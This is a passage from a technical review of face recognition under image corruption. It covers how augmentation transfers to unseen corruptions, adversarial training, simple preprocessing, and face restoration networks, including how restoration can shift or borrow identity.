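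Moderate augmentation does little harm to accuracy on clean photographs. In Gulshad and Aldahlawi's tests, average accuracy on five clean collections was 97.2% for ArcFace, 97.1% for ARoFace and 97.3% for DArFace. AgeDB-30 was the only collection on which both augmented networks did worse than ArcFace, by 0.5 and 0.2 points. In Luevano and colleagues' tests, training at 56 pixels even raised their compact network's accuracy on AgeDB-30 from 94.4% to 95.6%. They interpret this as regularisation, meaning that the harder task kept the network from fitting accidental details of the training set. Stronger degradation, with training at 14 pixels, lowered accuracy on five of six clean collections, and the network built for 32-pixel images scored only 93.5% on LFW and 75.2% on AgeDB-30.

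## How far augmentation protects against corruptions left out of training

A camera in use rarely produces exactly the corruptions used in training. A network trained with augmentation may have learned to recognise faces in corrupted images generally, or it may cope only with the training corruptions and others much like them. The usual definition of robustness requires the general ability. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) specifies that none of the test corruptions may occur in the training data. The best experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2021 and use photographs of objects, so their results apply to faces only by analogy.

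### Training on one noise and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network on one type of distortion and tested it on all of them. Every network beat human observers by a large margin on its own distortion. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy. The worst failure was between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which adds a random amount from a fixed range to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing on the other.

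Training on more distortions did not protect networks against a noise type left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving uniform noise out of one set and salt-and-pepper noise out of the other. Each network did well on its eight distortions but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of its training, where a specialised network scored above 70%. One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched, so a network can handle it by giving little weight to extreme values. That does not help with uniform noise, which changes every pixel. The uniform noise test was also harder because the images were first turned grey and reduced to 30% contrast.

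*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports a more favourable result. Fine-tuning a trained ImageNet classifier on images with Gaussian noise of a suitable strength also improved its accuracy on blur, weather effects and digital corruptions. Varying the strength from image to image reduced robustness to these other corruptions.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

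Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how close an augmentation comes to a test corruption. They used a network trained without the augmentations under study to turn each image x into a feature vector φ(x). They represented a transformation t by the average shift in features that it causes,

s(t) = mean over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)],

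and defined the distance between an augmentation scheme A and a corruption C as

d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖s(a) − mean over c in C of s(c)‖.

The formula uses the nearest augmentation because a network seems to need only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise's share of the mixture fell almost to zero.

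They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of nine simple transformations. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave lower error. None of the schemes included blur, but overlaying shifted copies of an image helped against motion blur because the result looks blurred. Colour changes did not help.

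A network can do well on a corruption left out of its training because the training included a similar one. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) say two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. Their score rises when training on each corruption protects against the other. A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions counts the same ability several times.

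### AugMix and broad augmentation

AugMix, a method by Hendrycks and others, tries to cover many unknown corruptions by producing a wide variety of altered images. It applies random chains of simple transformations to copies of an image x and averages the results:

x' = w₀x + w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + …,

where each T is a chain, such as a shift followed by a colour change, and the random weights w add up to 1. An additional loss term penalises differences between the class probabilities for the clean and altered images. This is similar to the consistency terms used for faces, although those compare embeddings. Averaging shifted copies of a face could blur the small details that distinguish people, so face recognition would probably need weaker transformations than object recognition.

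To test whether such methods work beyond the standard benchmark, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They matched the difficulty of the two sets, so that a network with ordinary training had an error rate of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. AugMix reduced the error by 8.9 percentage points on ImageNet-C and by 5.3 on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, reduced it by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set.

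Even these averages depended on a few corruptions. With two of the ten excluded, Patch Gaussian scored almost the same as ordinary training (57.2% error against 57.4%), while AugMix still had a three-point advantage. Patch Gaussian also increased the error on some corruptions, such as simulated colour fringing, where it rose from 42.9% to 59.5% in a similar test on CIFAR-10. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from architecture or extra data did not consistently do worse on the new ImageNet corruptions, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

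### High and low frequencies

An image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this to explain why training on noise can make other corruptions worse. For a corruption c, they measured the fraction

‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²,

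where H keeps only the high frequencies. Noise scores high, while fog and low contrast score low because they mainly alter the broad pattern of the image.

Training on Gaussian noise raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 92.3%. It also lowered accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 71.9%, on low contrast from 82.3% to 57.0% and on clean images from 96.3% to 93.7%. Yin and colleagues argue that such training makes the network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, which fog and low contrast disturb. To test this, they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, and the network trained without Gaussian noise made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

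In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results, the average hides this trade-off. Across the nine corruptions that were not noise, average accuracy was 53.5% with ordinary training and 53.7% with noise training. But noise training raised accuracy on frosted-glass blur by 10 points and lowered it by 10 on fog and 9 on low contrast. They picked the noise strength at random for each training step. This may be why they saw less overall benefit than the 2020 work, which used a single well-chosen strength.

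Matching fog's frequencies in training is not enough to protect against it. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy on level 5 fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images hold most of their content in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as harder to obtain. The similarity account is also weaker for fog, since distance did not predict fog error for AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

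AutoAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.3% to 86.1%, even after Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness operations to avoid training on the test corruptions. Accuracy improved on every corruption except pixelation.

### Leaving out one corruption at a time

The most direct test of transfer is to train on every corruption except one and test on the missing one. Yin and colleagues did this for 13 corruptions on CIFAR-10, using the same severity level in training and testing. The table shows results for ten of the corruptions, averaged over the five severity levels. With ordinary training, accuracy on clean images was 96.3%.

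| Corruption left out | Ordinary training (%) | Training on all the others (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 | 92 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 | 90 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 93.5 | 89 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 95.0 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 93.7 | 89 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 | 85 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 | 72 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 | 56 |
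| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 88.1 | 49 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 | 10 |

Augmentation recovers the largest share of the loss for corruptions that closely resemble others in the training set. A network trained without shot noise still sees speckle noise, and one trained without defocus blur still sees Gaussian blur. Fog does not closely resemble any of the other corruptions, and training on all of them recovers only a tenth of the loss. The share for contrast lies in between.

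Impulse noise fits this pattern less well, because it closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, on which the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight other distortions almost completely failed. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on two related noises instead of one, and its training and test images had matching severity levels. Either difference may explain its better result, but no experiment tests them separately.

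### What transfers in face recognition

The published AdaFace network provides a rough test on faces. Kim and colleagues trained it with random crops, reduced resolution and changes of colour and brightness, but without added noise. In tests by Kang and colleagues, it had the highest accuracy of all 19 networks on low contrast, pixelation and random occlusion. All three resemble its augmentations, including low contrast, because darkening an image by scaling its pixel values also shrinks the differences between them. AdaFace scored lower than ArcFace on Gaussian noise (87.7% against 93.2%) and defocus blur (87.3% against 88.3%).

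The similarity account predicts this pattern, but the ArcFace network has a different architecture from AdaFace. ArcFace-IR is a fairer comparison because it has the same IResNet50 architecture as AdaFace.

| Corruption | Similar AdaFace augmentation | ArcFace-IR (%) | AdaFace (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Colour and brightness | 89.2 | 99.1 | +9.9 |
| Random occlusion | Cropping | 95.2 | 98.4 | +3.2 |
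| Pixelation | Reduced resolution | 99.2 | 99.8 | +0.6 |
| Defocus blur | Reduced resolution, loosely | 89.1 | 87.3 | −1.8 |
| Fog | None | 92.2 | 91.0 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian noise | None | 87.1 | 87.7 | +0.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | None | 74.5 | 87.1 | +12.6 |

The two networks are now about level on Gaussian noise, where AdaFace had seemed weaker. AdaFace keeps its large gain on low contrast and its smaller one on occlusion, but its biggest gain is on salt-and-pepper noise, which resembles none of the augmentations. It should also have an advantage on defocus blur, because shrinking and re-enlarging a face blurs it, but it does not. The test blur may be much stronger than anything in its training.

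These comparisons do not isolate the effect of augmentation, because AdaFace and ArcFace-IR have different loss functions and may have had different training data. TransFace (96.9%) and ElasticFace (95.5%) also do better than ArcFace-IR on low contrast, so AdaFace's colour changes may account for only part of its lead. A controlled test would train one network on the same photographs with and without each augmentation.

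Overlapping corruptions also distort the overall ranking. AdaFace and the original ArcFace network both average 95.2% over the 20 corruptions, but five of these are kinds of noise, which ArcFace handles better. If the five counted as a single corruption, AdaFace would average 96.7% and ArcFace 95.7%.

The work on misaligned faces also suggests that augmentation gives limited protection against corruptions left out of training. Training on misaligned faces did not protect ARoFace against low resolution, and training on crops and low-resolution images did not protect AdaFace against misalignment.

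None of the face recognition studies cited here trained a network on every corruption but one and tested it on the one left out. Such a test would have to leave out a whole family of similar corruptions to be informative. A network trained on shot and speckle noise could score well on Gaussian noise and still be vulnerable to unfamiliar corruptions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random corruptions with the most harmful small perturbation that the training program can find for each image. If f is the network and δ the perturbation, it looks for the weights that minimise

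E_xy [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where ε limits the size of δ. In the version called PGD, the program finds δ by repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. ARoFace searches for harmful misalignments in the same way. TRADES, another version, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty when the perturbation changes the network's output.

Adversarial training is meant to defend against deliberate attacks, but it may also help with natural noise. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 82.8%. It lowered accuracy on fog from 90.0% to 72.6% and on clean images from 96.3% to 87.3%.

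The results on faces are worse. Kang and colleagues tested seven adversarially trained networks, three with TRADES and four with PGD. These networks scored between 84.6% and 94.9% on clean LFW images and averaged between 73.9% and 82.8% on corrupted ones. The ordinary IResNet50 networks in the same benchmark, including AdaFace, scored above 99% on clean images and between 90.7% and 95.2% on corrupted ones. Most of the adversarially trained networks did worse on clean images than the ordinary networks did on corrupted ones.

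Across seven networks and 20 corruptions, an adversarially trained network beat the ordinary network with the same loss function only once. TRADES with the softmax loss, which has no margin, scored 68.3% on salt-and-pepper noise, against 64.7% without adversarial training. That recovers about 10% of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost to the noise. But on the same noise, TRADES lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 67.5% with CosFace and from 74.5% to 66.5% with ArcFace.

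The softmax networks still show the trade-off between frequencies. The table gives their accuracy and, in brackets, the fall from their own clean score.

| Corruption | Ordinary softmax (%) | TRADES with softmax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 90.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.7 (−34.8) | 68.3 (−22.3) |
| Gaussian noise | 81.8 (−17.8) | 79.1 (−11.6) |
| Defocus blur | 87.7 (−11.9) | 83.9 (−6.8) |
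| Random occlusion | 94.1 (−5.5) | 72.4 (−18.3) |
| Low contrast | 89.9 (−9.6) | 66.5 (−24.2) |
| Fog | 90.4 (−9.1) | 61.2 (−29.4) |

The TRADES network loses less accuracy to noise and blur than the ordinary network, but far more to fog and low contrast, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It is also nearly nine points less accurate on clean images, so it is more accurate than the ordinary network only on salt-and-pepper noise. Fog was the worst corruption for all seven adversarially trained networks, reducing their accuracy to between 56% and 61%, when guessing would give 50%. Differences in training data may explain some of the gap in clean accuracy, but they would not easily explain why the extra losses are so concentrated in fog and low contrast.

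## Cleaning the image before recognition

Training on corrupted faces requires access to the recognition network and enough computing power to retrain it. Many operators have neither, because they buy a finished network or pay for recognition as an online service. They can still process the image first to make it look more like the clear photographs the network handles well. The processing can be a line of arithmetic or a generative model far larger than the recognition network.

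### Simple transformations

Several simple transformations come from research on adversarial attacks. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels. JPEG re-encoding compresses and decodes the image, which discards fine detail. Random resizing and padding rescales the image slightly and places it at a random position inside a blank border.

An adversarial perturbation typically changes each pixel by only a few of its 256 brightness levels, in a precise pattern that rounding or moving the pixels can break up. Natural noise has no such pattern and is much stronger. The benchmark's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 brightness levels at its mildest setting and 97 at its most severe, so rounding each pixel by a few levels removes almost none of it.

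Kang and colleagues tested the three transformations on one network, an IResNet50 trained with the softmax loss. The table gives its accuracy on LFW-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Undefended (%) | Bit-depth reduction (%) | JPEG re-encoding (%) | Random resizing and padding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 91.17 | 91.19 | 90.93 | 90.71 |
| Low contrast | 89.92 | 90.92 | 89.13 | 88.79 |
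| Defocus blur | 87.65 | 87.11 | 87.38 | 86.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.77 | 81.74 | 80.61 | 81.34 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.73 | 64.83 | 66.48 | 64.27 |

Bit-depth reduction recovers about 0.2% of the accuracy lost to corruption, while JPEG re-encoding and random resizing and padding make the loss slightly larger. JPEG re-encoding raises accuracy by nearly two points on salt-and-pepper noise but lowers it by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each of the other four kinds of noise. Noise disturbs coarse detail as well as fine detail, so much of it survives compression, which also adds artefacts. Random resizing and padding lowers accuracy on all 20 corruptions because it moves faces out of the standard position set by the alignment program, and recognition networks are less accurate on misaligned faces.

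A median filter is a more natural choice for salt-and-pepper noise, though Kang's team did not test one. It replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, usually 3 × 3 pixels. In a smooth area, the filtered pixel is black only if at least five of the nine pixels have turned black. If the noise hits 20% of pixels and turns half of them black and half white, the filter leaves about 0.2% of pixels black or white. At 50% noise, it leaves about 10%.

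The median filter is less effective against Gaussian noise. It reduces the standard deviation in smooth areas by about 60%, slightly less than plain averaging would, and it erases details about a pixel wide. But salt-and-pepper noise harms undefended networks the most, and it may also be among the corruptions that take the least computation to remove. A large restoration model should therefore have to outperform a median filter on this noise, but the results below don't include that comparison.

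### Contrast stretching

Low contrast is the other corruption that simple arithmetic should largely repair. Stretching reverses the corruption formula:

x̂ = m + (x' − m)/c,

where, as before, x' is the corrupted image, m its mean and c the contrast factor.

For an image with a mean of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the corruption at its most severe setting (c = 0.05) squeezes the full range into the values from 114 to 127, so only about 13 of the 256 grey levels remain. Stretching restores the full range of brightness but leaves gaps of 20 levels between neighbouring values, because 119 becomes 100 while 120 stays at 120. Original values from 91 to 109 all become 119 when the image is corrupted, so they all become 100 after stretching.

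The rounding error is at most about 10 levels and typically about 6. The typical error is less than a third of the mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark, under which 18 of the 19 networks tested by Kang and colleagues still score above 97%. The comparison is rough, because rounding produces visible bands on smooth skin, whereas noise produces speckle. Images with only 13 grey levels still contain enough information to identify a face, since AdaFace scores 98.4% at the most severe setting without stretching. ArcFace-IR, which has the same architecture, scores 54.7% on the same images. Most networks seem to fail because they have never learned from such images, and stretching would give them more familiar ones.

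Real low-contrast photographs are harder to repair. The program has to estimate c, for example from the darkest and brightest few percent of pixels. Stretching also multiplies any noise the camera added after the contrast fell. At c = 0.05, sensor noise of one grey level becomes noise of 20 levels, equal to the mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. Fog varies across the image, so no single pair of values for m and c can undo it.

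### How restoration networks rebuild a face

Blur and heavy noise cannot be reversed exactly, because many different clean faces could have produced the same corrupted image. A restoration network uses a facial prior, which is knowledge of what faces usually look like, learned from clean photographs, to select one of them. Most such networks are "blind", meaning they receive the corrupted face without any information about the corruption. Three well-known ones each use a different kind of generative model.

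GFPGAN (2021) takes its prior from StyleGAN2, a generator that can already draw realistic faces of people who do not exist. A first network removes some of the degradation and extracts two things from the corrupted face: a compact code for the sort of face to draw, and maps of the features found at each position. The generator draws a face from the code, while the maps correct half of its internal features:

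F = [F₁, a ⊙ F₂ + b].

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two halves of the generator's features, ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and a and b come from the maps. The untouched half favours realism and the corrected half favours fidelity to the input. This balance is fixed in the design, so the user cannot adjust it.

CodeFormer (2022) assembles faces from a fixed stock of parts. During training it learns a codebook of 1,024 feature vectors from clean faces, and it represents any face as a 16 × 16 grid of codebook entries. Given a corrupted face, a transformer predicts which entry belongs in each of the 256 positions, and a decoder turns the grid into an image. Every entry comes from clean faces, so the output tends to look clean even when the input contains little information. The user can bring back more of the input with a weight w between 0 and 1:

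F = F_d + w · (a ⊙ F_d + b),

where F_d stands for the decoder's features, and a and b depend on the corrupted image. At w = 0 the face comes from the codebook alone and looks best. At w = 1 it stays closest to the input, including some of the corruption.

DiffBIR (2024) works in two stages. A restoration network first removes noise and blur, leaving a smooth face with little texture. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, then turns random noise step by step into a detailed face, using the smooth face as a guide. A guidance setting controls how strongly each step pulls the result towards the smooth face. A low value gives more detail, but much of it is invented. Because the second stage starts from random noise, two runs on the same image can produce different invented details.

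### How a plausible face can be the wrong person's

A restored face contains no more evidence about who is in the picture than the corrupted image did. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality:

I(Y; R(x')) ≤ I(Y; x'),

where Y is the person's identity, x' the corrupted image, R the restoration network and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The prior adds knowledge about faces in general and none about this particular face. Restoration can therefore help only by putting the remaining evidence into a form that the recognition network can use, and it may destroy some of the evidence on the way.

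Suppose that 80% of people have curved eyebrows and 20% have straight ones, and that blur has made the two indistinguishable. A restorer that always outputs the more likely shape gives everyone curved eyebrows. This makes strangers look more alike, a small step towards collapse. A restorer that chooses at random in those proportions gives two photographs the same shape 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether or not they show the same person. Two images of one person therefore disagree the other 32% of the time, which is drift. Both restorers' outputs look natural. A face contains many such details, and errors in several of them can turn the restored face into someone else's.

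*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists smooth skin, facial symmetry and typical feature positions among the assumptions that restoration models learn from their training data. Restoring an image of an asymmetrical face may therefore remove the asymmetry that would have identified the person. The restoration paper *IQPFR* (2025) acknowledges that no method, including its own, can preserve identity perfectly, and that the change can mislead anyone trying to recognise the person from the restored image.

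Restoration can change the identity of a face, which researchers call "identity drift". Ordinary measures of image quality don't detect this, so *LAFR* (2025) compares each restored face with its clean original and counts a success if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.6. This test identifies failures in which the restored face is sharp and natural-looking but shows the wrong person. However, it only compares images of the same person, so it can't show whether restoration also makes images of different people match.

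### Three restorers and 19 recognition networks

Kang and colleagues applied the three restorers to LFW-C and report how much each one changed the accuracy of their 19 networks. They do not give the severity level, but the figures seem to come from a single level. LFW has 6,000 pairs, so accuracy at one level changes in steps of a sixtieth of a percentage point. The changes for individual networks fit these steps, whereas averages over five levels would change in finer ones.

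Adding the changes to the undefended scores rules out levels 1, 2 and 5. At levels 1 and 2 some restored scores would exceed 100%, and at level 5 some would be as low as 38%, well below guessing. Level 3 fits much better than level 4. At level 3 all 19 networks would score between 95.1% and 98.7% on Gaussian noise after GFPGAN, a plausibly narrow range for networks that receive the same cleaned images. At level 4 the scores would range from 73% to 92%. The table below therefore assumes level 3 for the undefended scores and averages all 19 networks.

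| Corruption | Undefended, level 3 (%) | GFPGAN (change in points) | CodeFormer (change in points) | DiffBIR (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 68.9 | +20.7 | +22.3 | +18.0 |
| Shot noise | 85.5 | +11.5 | +10.7 | +5.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.5 | +8.9 | +8.2 | +4.0 |
| Facial distortion | 92.1 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| JPEG compression | 99.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
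| Random occlusion | 93.9 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Fog | 93.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| Defocus blur | 91.6 | −1.3 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
| Low contrast | 98.2 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −10.5 |

Restoration works well on noise. Measured against an average clean accuracy of 99.4%, GFPGAN recovers 82% of the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise and 68% of that lost to salt-and-pepper noise. CodeFormer recovers 75% and 73%, and DiffBIR 37% and 59%. By comparison, the best transformation in the softmax test recovered about 5% of the accuracy lost to salt-and-pepper noise, though that test covered all five levels.

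On most other corruptions, restoration either has no effect or lowers accuracy. Averaged over the 15 corruptions that are not noise, accuracy falls by 0.2 points with GFPGAN, 0.6 with CodeFormer and 2.4 with DiffBIR. DiffBIR nearly doubles the accuracy lost to defocus blur. Low contrast at level 3 lowers the undefended networks' accuracy by only 1.2 points, which leaves almost nothing to repair, and DiffBIR lowers it by another 10.5. These figures do not show how the restorers would perform at level 5, where most networks fail on low-contrast images.

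Kang's team attributes the gains on noise to the restorers being designed mainly to remove noise and blur, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because all three made defocus blur worse. A more likely reason is that a restorer can recover more detail from a noisy image than from a strongly blurred one. The errors in neighbouring pixels of a noisy image are independent, so averaging removes much of the noise and reveals the detail beneath. Strong blur removes the detail, so the restorer has to supply it from its prior.

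### Why the most robust networks lose

The same restorer can raise one network's accuracy and lower another's. Averaged over all 20 corruptions, SphereFace gains 7.8 points with GFPGAN, 6.6 with CodeFormer and 4.7 with DiffBIR, while AdaFace loses 2.1, 2.3 and 5.6 points respectively with the same restorers. GFPGAN and DiffBIR both lower AdaFace's accuracy on every corruption.

Kang and colleagues suggest that AdaFace already copes with the corruption, so it gains little from cleaning and still suffers when the restorer distorts facial landmarks. The level 3 scores support this. Under Gaussian noise, GFPGAN raises SphereFace from 71.3% to 95.1% but lowers AdaFace from 98.0% to 97.5%. Under defocus blur, it takes AdaFace from the most accurate of the 19 networks, at 97.4%, to the least accurate, at 86.8%, while the others end up between 87.8% and 92.3%. Restoration moves every network, up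 or down, to roughly the same accuracy, which depends on how much identity information the restorer preserves.

Robustness to the corruption in question matters here, not accuracy on clean images. TopoFR, one of the best networks on clean faces, scores only 86.5% under level 3 Gaussian noise. GFPGAN raises its accuracy to 98.7%, which recovers 92% of the loss and puts it ahead of undefended AdaFace. A fragile network with a restorer can therefore outperform a more robust network without one, at least for noise.

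Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which they varied only the training data of one recognition network. They used BRIAR, a collection of videos filmed at distances that reach a kilometre or more, and measured the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Training data | Without restoration (%) | With restoration (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs with ordinary augmentation | 28.99 | 31.13 | +2.14 |
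| The same, plus real low-quality images | 32.58 | 32.83 | +0.25 |
| The same, plus restored versions of those images | 35.22 | 35.53 | +0.31 |

Restoring images before recognition gained two points for the network trained on clear photographs, but almost nothing once the network had learned from real low-quality images. Restored images helped more as training data. Adding them to the training set raised the acceptance rate by 2.6 points but lowered the rank-20 rate (the share of searches that place the right person among the top 20) by 0.7 points.

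### Super-resolution, turbulence and real images

The earliest work on restoring faces for recognition dealt with low resolution. Super-resolution enlarges a small face and fills in the missing detail. Li and colleagues' survey describes a study in which it made faces larger than 32 × 32 pixels easier to recognise, but some methods failed on faces of 8 × 8 pixels and gave little improvement. This matches the results for noise and blur. Super-resolution helps when the image still contains identifying detail, and a face of only 64 pixels contains little.

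Studies of restoration under atmospheric turbulence have produced conflicting results. *OSDFace* (2024) presents a restorer that compresses the many steps of a diffusion model into one. It reports that ArcFace makes fewer errors on LFW images with simulated turbulence after the restorer has cleaned them. The improvement grows with the strength of the turbulence, and the similarity scores of genuine and impostor pairs lie further apart. The result is more convincing because the restorer was not trained on turbulence.

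Guo and colleagues found no such benefit on real turbulence when they placed a video restorer designed for turbulence in front of AdaFace and tested it on BRIAR. The share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% rose from 62.6% to 63.5%, but the rank-20 rate fell from 87.2% to 86.5%. At a threshold where 1% of searches for people not in the gallery return a false hit, the share of searches that missed an enrolled person rose from 51.2% to 51.6%. Averaged over the three measures, restoration was slightly worse than no restoration. The real footage also has heavy compression, varied poses and occlusion, which a turbulence simulator does not produce, and AdaFace is one of the networks with the least to gain from restoration.

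On a subset of videos chosen for strong long-range turbulence, the rank-20 rate was 45.3% without restoration and 46.7% with a restorer trained on data from a more accurate turbulence simulator. A restorer trained with the older simulator reached 46.4%, so the more accurate one added only 0.3 points of the 1.4-point gain that Guo's team credits to it.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested CodeFormer in a setting closer to police work. Each trial compared a source image with a line-up of six photographs, one of the same person and five of the most similar faces of other people in a collection of about 490,000 images. The system succeeded if it ranked the right photograph first. They mainly studied frontalisation, which redraws a turned head so that it faces the camera, and applied CodeFormer afterwards, with w = 0.7, to clean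 up the artefacts.

| Processing of the line-up photographs | ArcFace (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 73.0 |
| Frontalisation with CFR-GAN | 80.4 | 58.7 |
| The same, then CodeFormer | 77.8 | 68.7 |
| Frontalisation with NextFace | 43.4 | 25.0 |
| The same, then CodeFormer | 56.6 | 46.4 |

Both networks were less accurate with every kind of processing than with none. After frontalisation with CFR-GAN, CodeFormer raised FaceNet's accuracy by 10 points and lowered ArcFace's by 2.6, so here too the weaker network gained and the stronger one lost. After NextFace, which did far more damage, CodeFormer helped both. Norman and Farid report no result for CodeFormer without frontalisation, so the experiment does not show how it would affect accuracy on the original photographs. They also left the source image unprocessed, so the networks had to match an original photograph with a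 redrawn one, as they would at a border gate that restores only the probe image.

### Training a restorer to preserve identity

If restorers lose identity because nothing in their training protects it, the obvious remedy is to add a loss that does. The usual identity loss passes the restored face and the clean original through a recognition network f and penalises the difference:

L_id = 1 − cos(f(R(x')), f(x)).

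Engineers add this identity loss to the losses for pixel accuracy and realism, and keep the recognition network f frozen during training. GFPGAN includes such a loss, with ArcFace as f. Its results with AdaFace show that the loss does not guarantee better recognition.

An identity loss also makes evaluation harder. A restorer trained with an ArcFace identity loss may learn patterns that affect ArcFace but not other networks, much as an adversarial perturbation works on the network it was computed for. A high ArcFace score would then partly reflect that training. *LAFR* calls this "metric leakage" and adds that ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restorer needs to get right. A fair test would use a recognition network not used in training and include impostor pairs.

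Guo and colleagues took the idea furthest by training the restorer directly on the recognition task. Video frames pass through the restorer, then alignment, then AdaFace, whose loss is used to update the restorer. This requires the alignment step to be differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in the restored frame affects the aligned crop. Real long-range videos have no clean originals, so the first version used the recognition loss alone.

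That version produced much worse images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, fell from 31.9 to 15.7 decibels, which means the typical error per pixel rose from about 6 to about 42 on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Yet recognition hardly changed. The share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 63.5% to 63.6%, the rank-20 rate from 86.5% to 86.8%, and the share of missed searches from 51.6% to 52.5%. This is strong evidence that how good a restored face looks has little to do with how well a network recognises it.

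To prevent this, they kept a frozen copy of the original restorer as a teacher and penalised departures from its output:

L = L_recognition + λ · ‖R_teacher(x') − R_student(x')‖₁,

where the last term is the sum of the absolute pixel differences and λ sets its weight. Recognition was best at λ = 600, while visual quality went on improving until about λ = 1,000. With this loss, the picture quality returned to 32.0 decibels and recognition improved slightly, to 64.1% of genuine pairs accepted, a rank-20 rate of 87.4% and 49.9% of searches missed. Restoring the whole frame before alignment gave better results than restoring the aligned crop (63.7%, 86.5% and 51.4%), probably because the crop lacks the surrounding context and separate alignment makes consecutive frames inconsistent.

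Joint training accounts for only part of these gains of about a point, because the full system also skips restoration for videos that a classifier judges to be clean. That step alone lowered the share of missed searches to 49.9%. Adding joint training raised the share of genuine pairs accepted by 0.8 points and the rank-20 rate by 0.5 points, but did not reduce missed searches further. Guo's team does not report how much results vary between training runs, so gains of this size could be partly chance.

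### Restoring from a reference photograph

Another way to preserve identity is to give the restorer a clear photograph of the same person. The photograph supplies details the corruption removed, such as the shape of an eyebrow or the position of a mole. *RestorerID* (2024) extracts personal features from a single reference image and uses them to guide the restoration. Unlike some earlier methods, it does not need further training for each new person. People voting on the results preferred it to blind restorers for both quality and identity, and the paper reports the clearest advantage on heavily degraded faces.

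Restoring a face with a reference photograph of the same person is useful for repairing family photographs, where the person's identity is known, but it is circular in verification. Suppose someone claims to be Anna, and the system restores the probe using Anna's enrolled photograph as the reference. The restorer adds Anna's features to the face before the system compares it with Anna's template. Part of the similarity therefore comes from Anna's enrolled data, even if the person in front of the camera is an impostor.

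A simple model shows how quickly this becomes dangerous. Let p be the embedding of the probe and r that of the reference, both of length 1, and suppose that restoration produces an embedding in the direction

(1 − w)p + w r,

where w is the reference's share. For a stranger, p and r are at right angles, and the similarity between the restored face and the template is

w / √((1 − w)² + w²).

The similarity is 0 without a reference, 0.24 at w = 0.2 and 0.71 at w = 0.5. A system that accepts similarities above 0.4, like the one in the simple model earlier, would start to admit strangers once about 30% of the result came from the reference.

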